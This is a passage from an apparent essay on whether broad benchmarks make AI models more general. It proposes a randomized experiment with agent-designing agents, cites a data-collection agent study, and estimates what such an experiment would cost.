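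One of the largest gains in generality had little to do with testing. Language models trained to predict the next word of web text began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks, as Epoch AI recalls, and their breadth came from the text. Agents' abilities can also influence testing, since researchers adopt broader tests once agents are good enough to attempt them.

Broad testing could still affect models by changing what training data companies buy. Google released Gemini 3 with a table of results on nineteen benchmarks. A company that expects readers to compare such tables has a reason to buy training data for every benchmark in them. Its model would become more general in the sense of doing more things, but it would have learned each one separately and would have no advantage on a task outside the table. In Epoch AI's contingent world, all progress happens this way and continues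 only as long as someone pays for each improvement.

### An experiment that would separate the claims

Researchers can't rerun the last decade with different benchmarks, but they could run a smaller version of that experiment using AI agents that design other agents. They would randomly assign many of these designer agents to optimize for one of two sets of tasks, say five tasks or fifty tasks from varied sources. Both groups would start from the same model and harness and have the same budget for runs. The researchers would then test every design on environments from sources that neither group had seen.

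In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent collects training data for a small language model over five rounds. After each round it sees the model's scores on benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. Hidden tests in the same five domains decide the final result. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the hidden scores by 2.3 points on average, with the largest gains in medicine and code. But even though the agent was aiming at all five domains, mathematics scores fell by more than four points on two of the three starting models.

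To test the causal claims, the experiment would need a group of agents that receive scores from only one domain. It would also need hidden tests from domains outside the five, since most of the current hidden tests use different questions from the same benchmarks.

Matching the amount of experience matters as much as matching the budget. Gaspard proposes a version of this comparison for discovered learning rules, in which one group keeps returning to a fixed set of games and the other keeps getting new ones, with the same total number of steps. If the group with new games produced a better rule, extra experience could not explain the difference.

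The experiment would be expensive but possible. If variance and costs matched those in Lehmann and Vahdati's harness study, detecting a three-point difference between two groups would take about 250 lineages in each and cost about $340,000 in total. Shi and colleagues spent slightly less than that running their full pool of tasks to build Harbor-Index.

Even then, the result would test only part of the argument for narrow targets, which is that methods developed on them later spread to other domains. Testing whether they spread needs a second stage, in which new designers receive the best method from each group, without knowing which group it came from, and a small budget to adapt it to an unfamiliar domain. If methods from the five-task group adapted as quickly as the others, their lower scores on unseen environments would matter much less.
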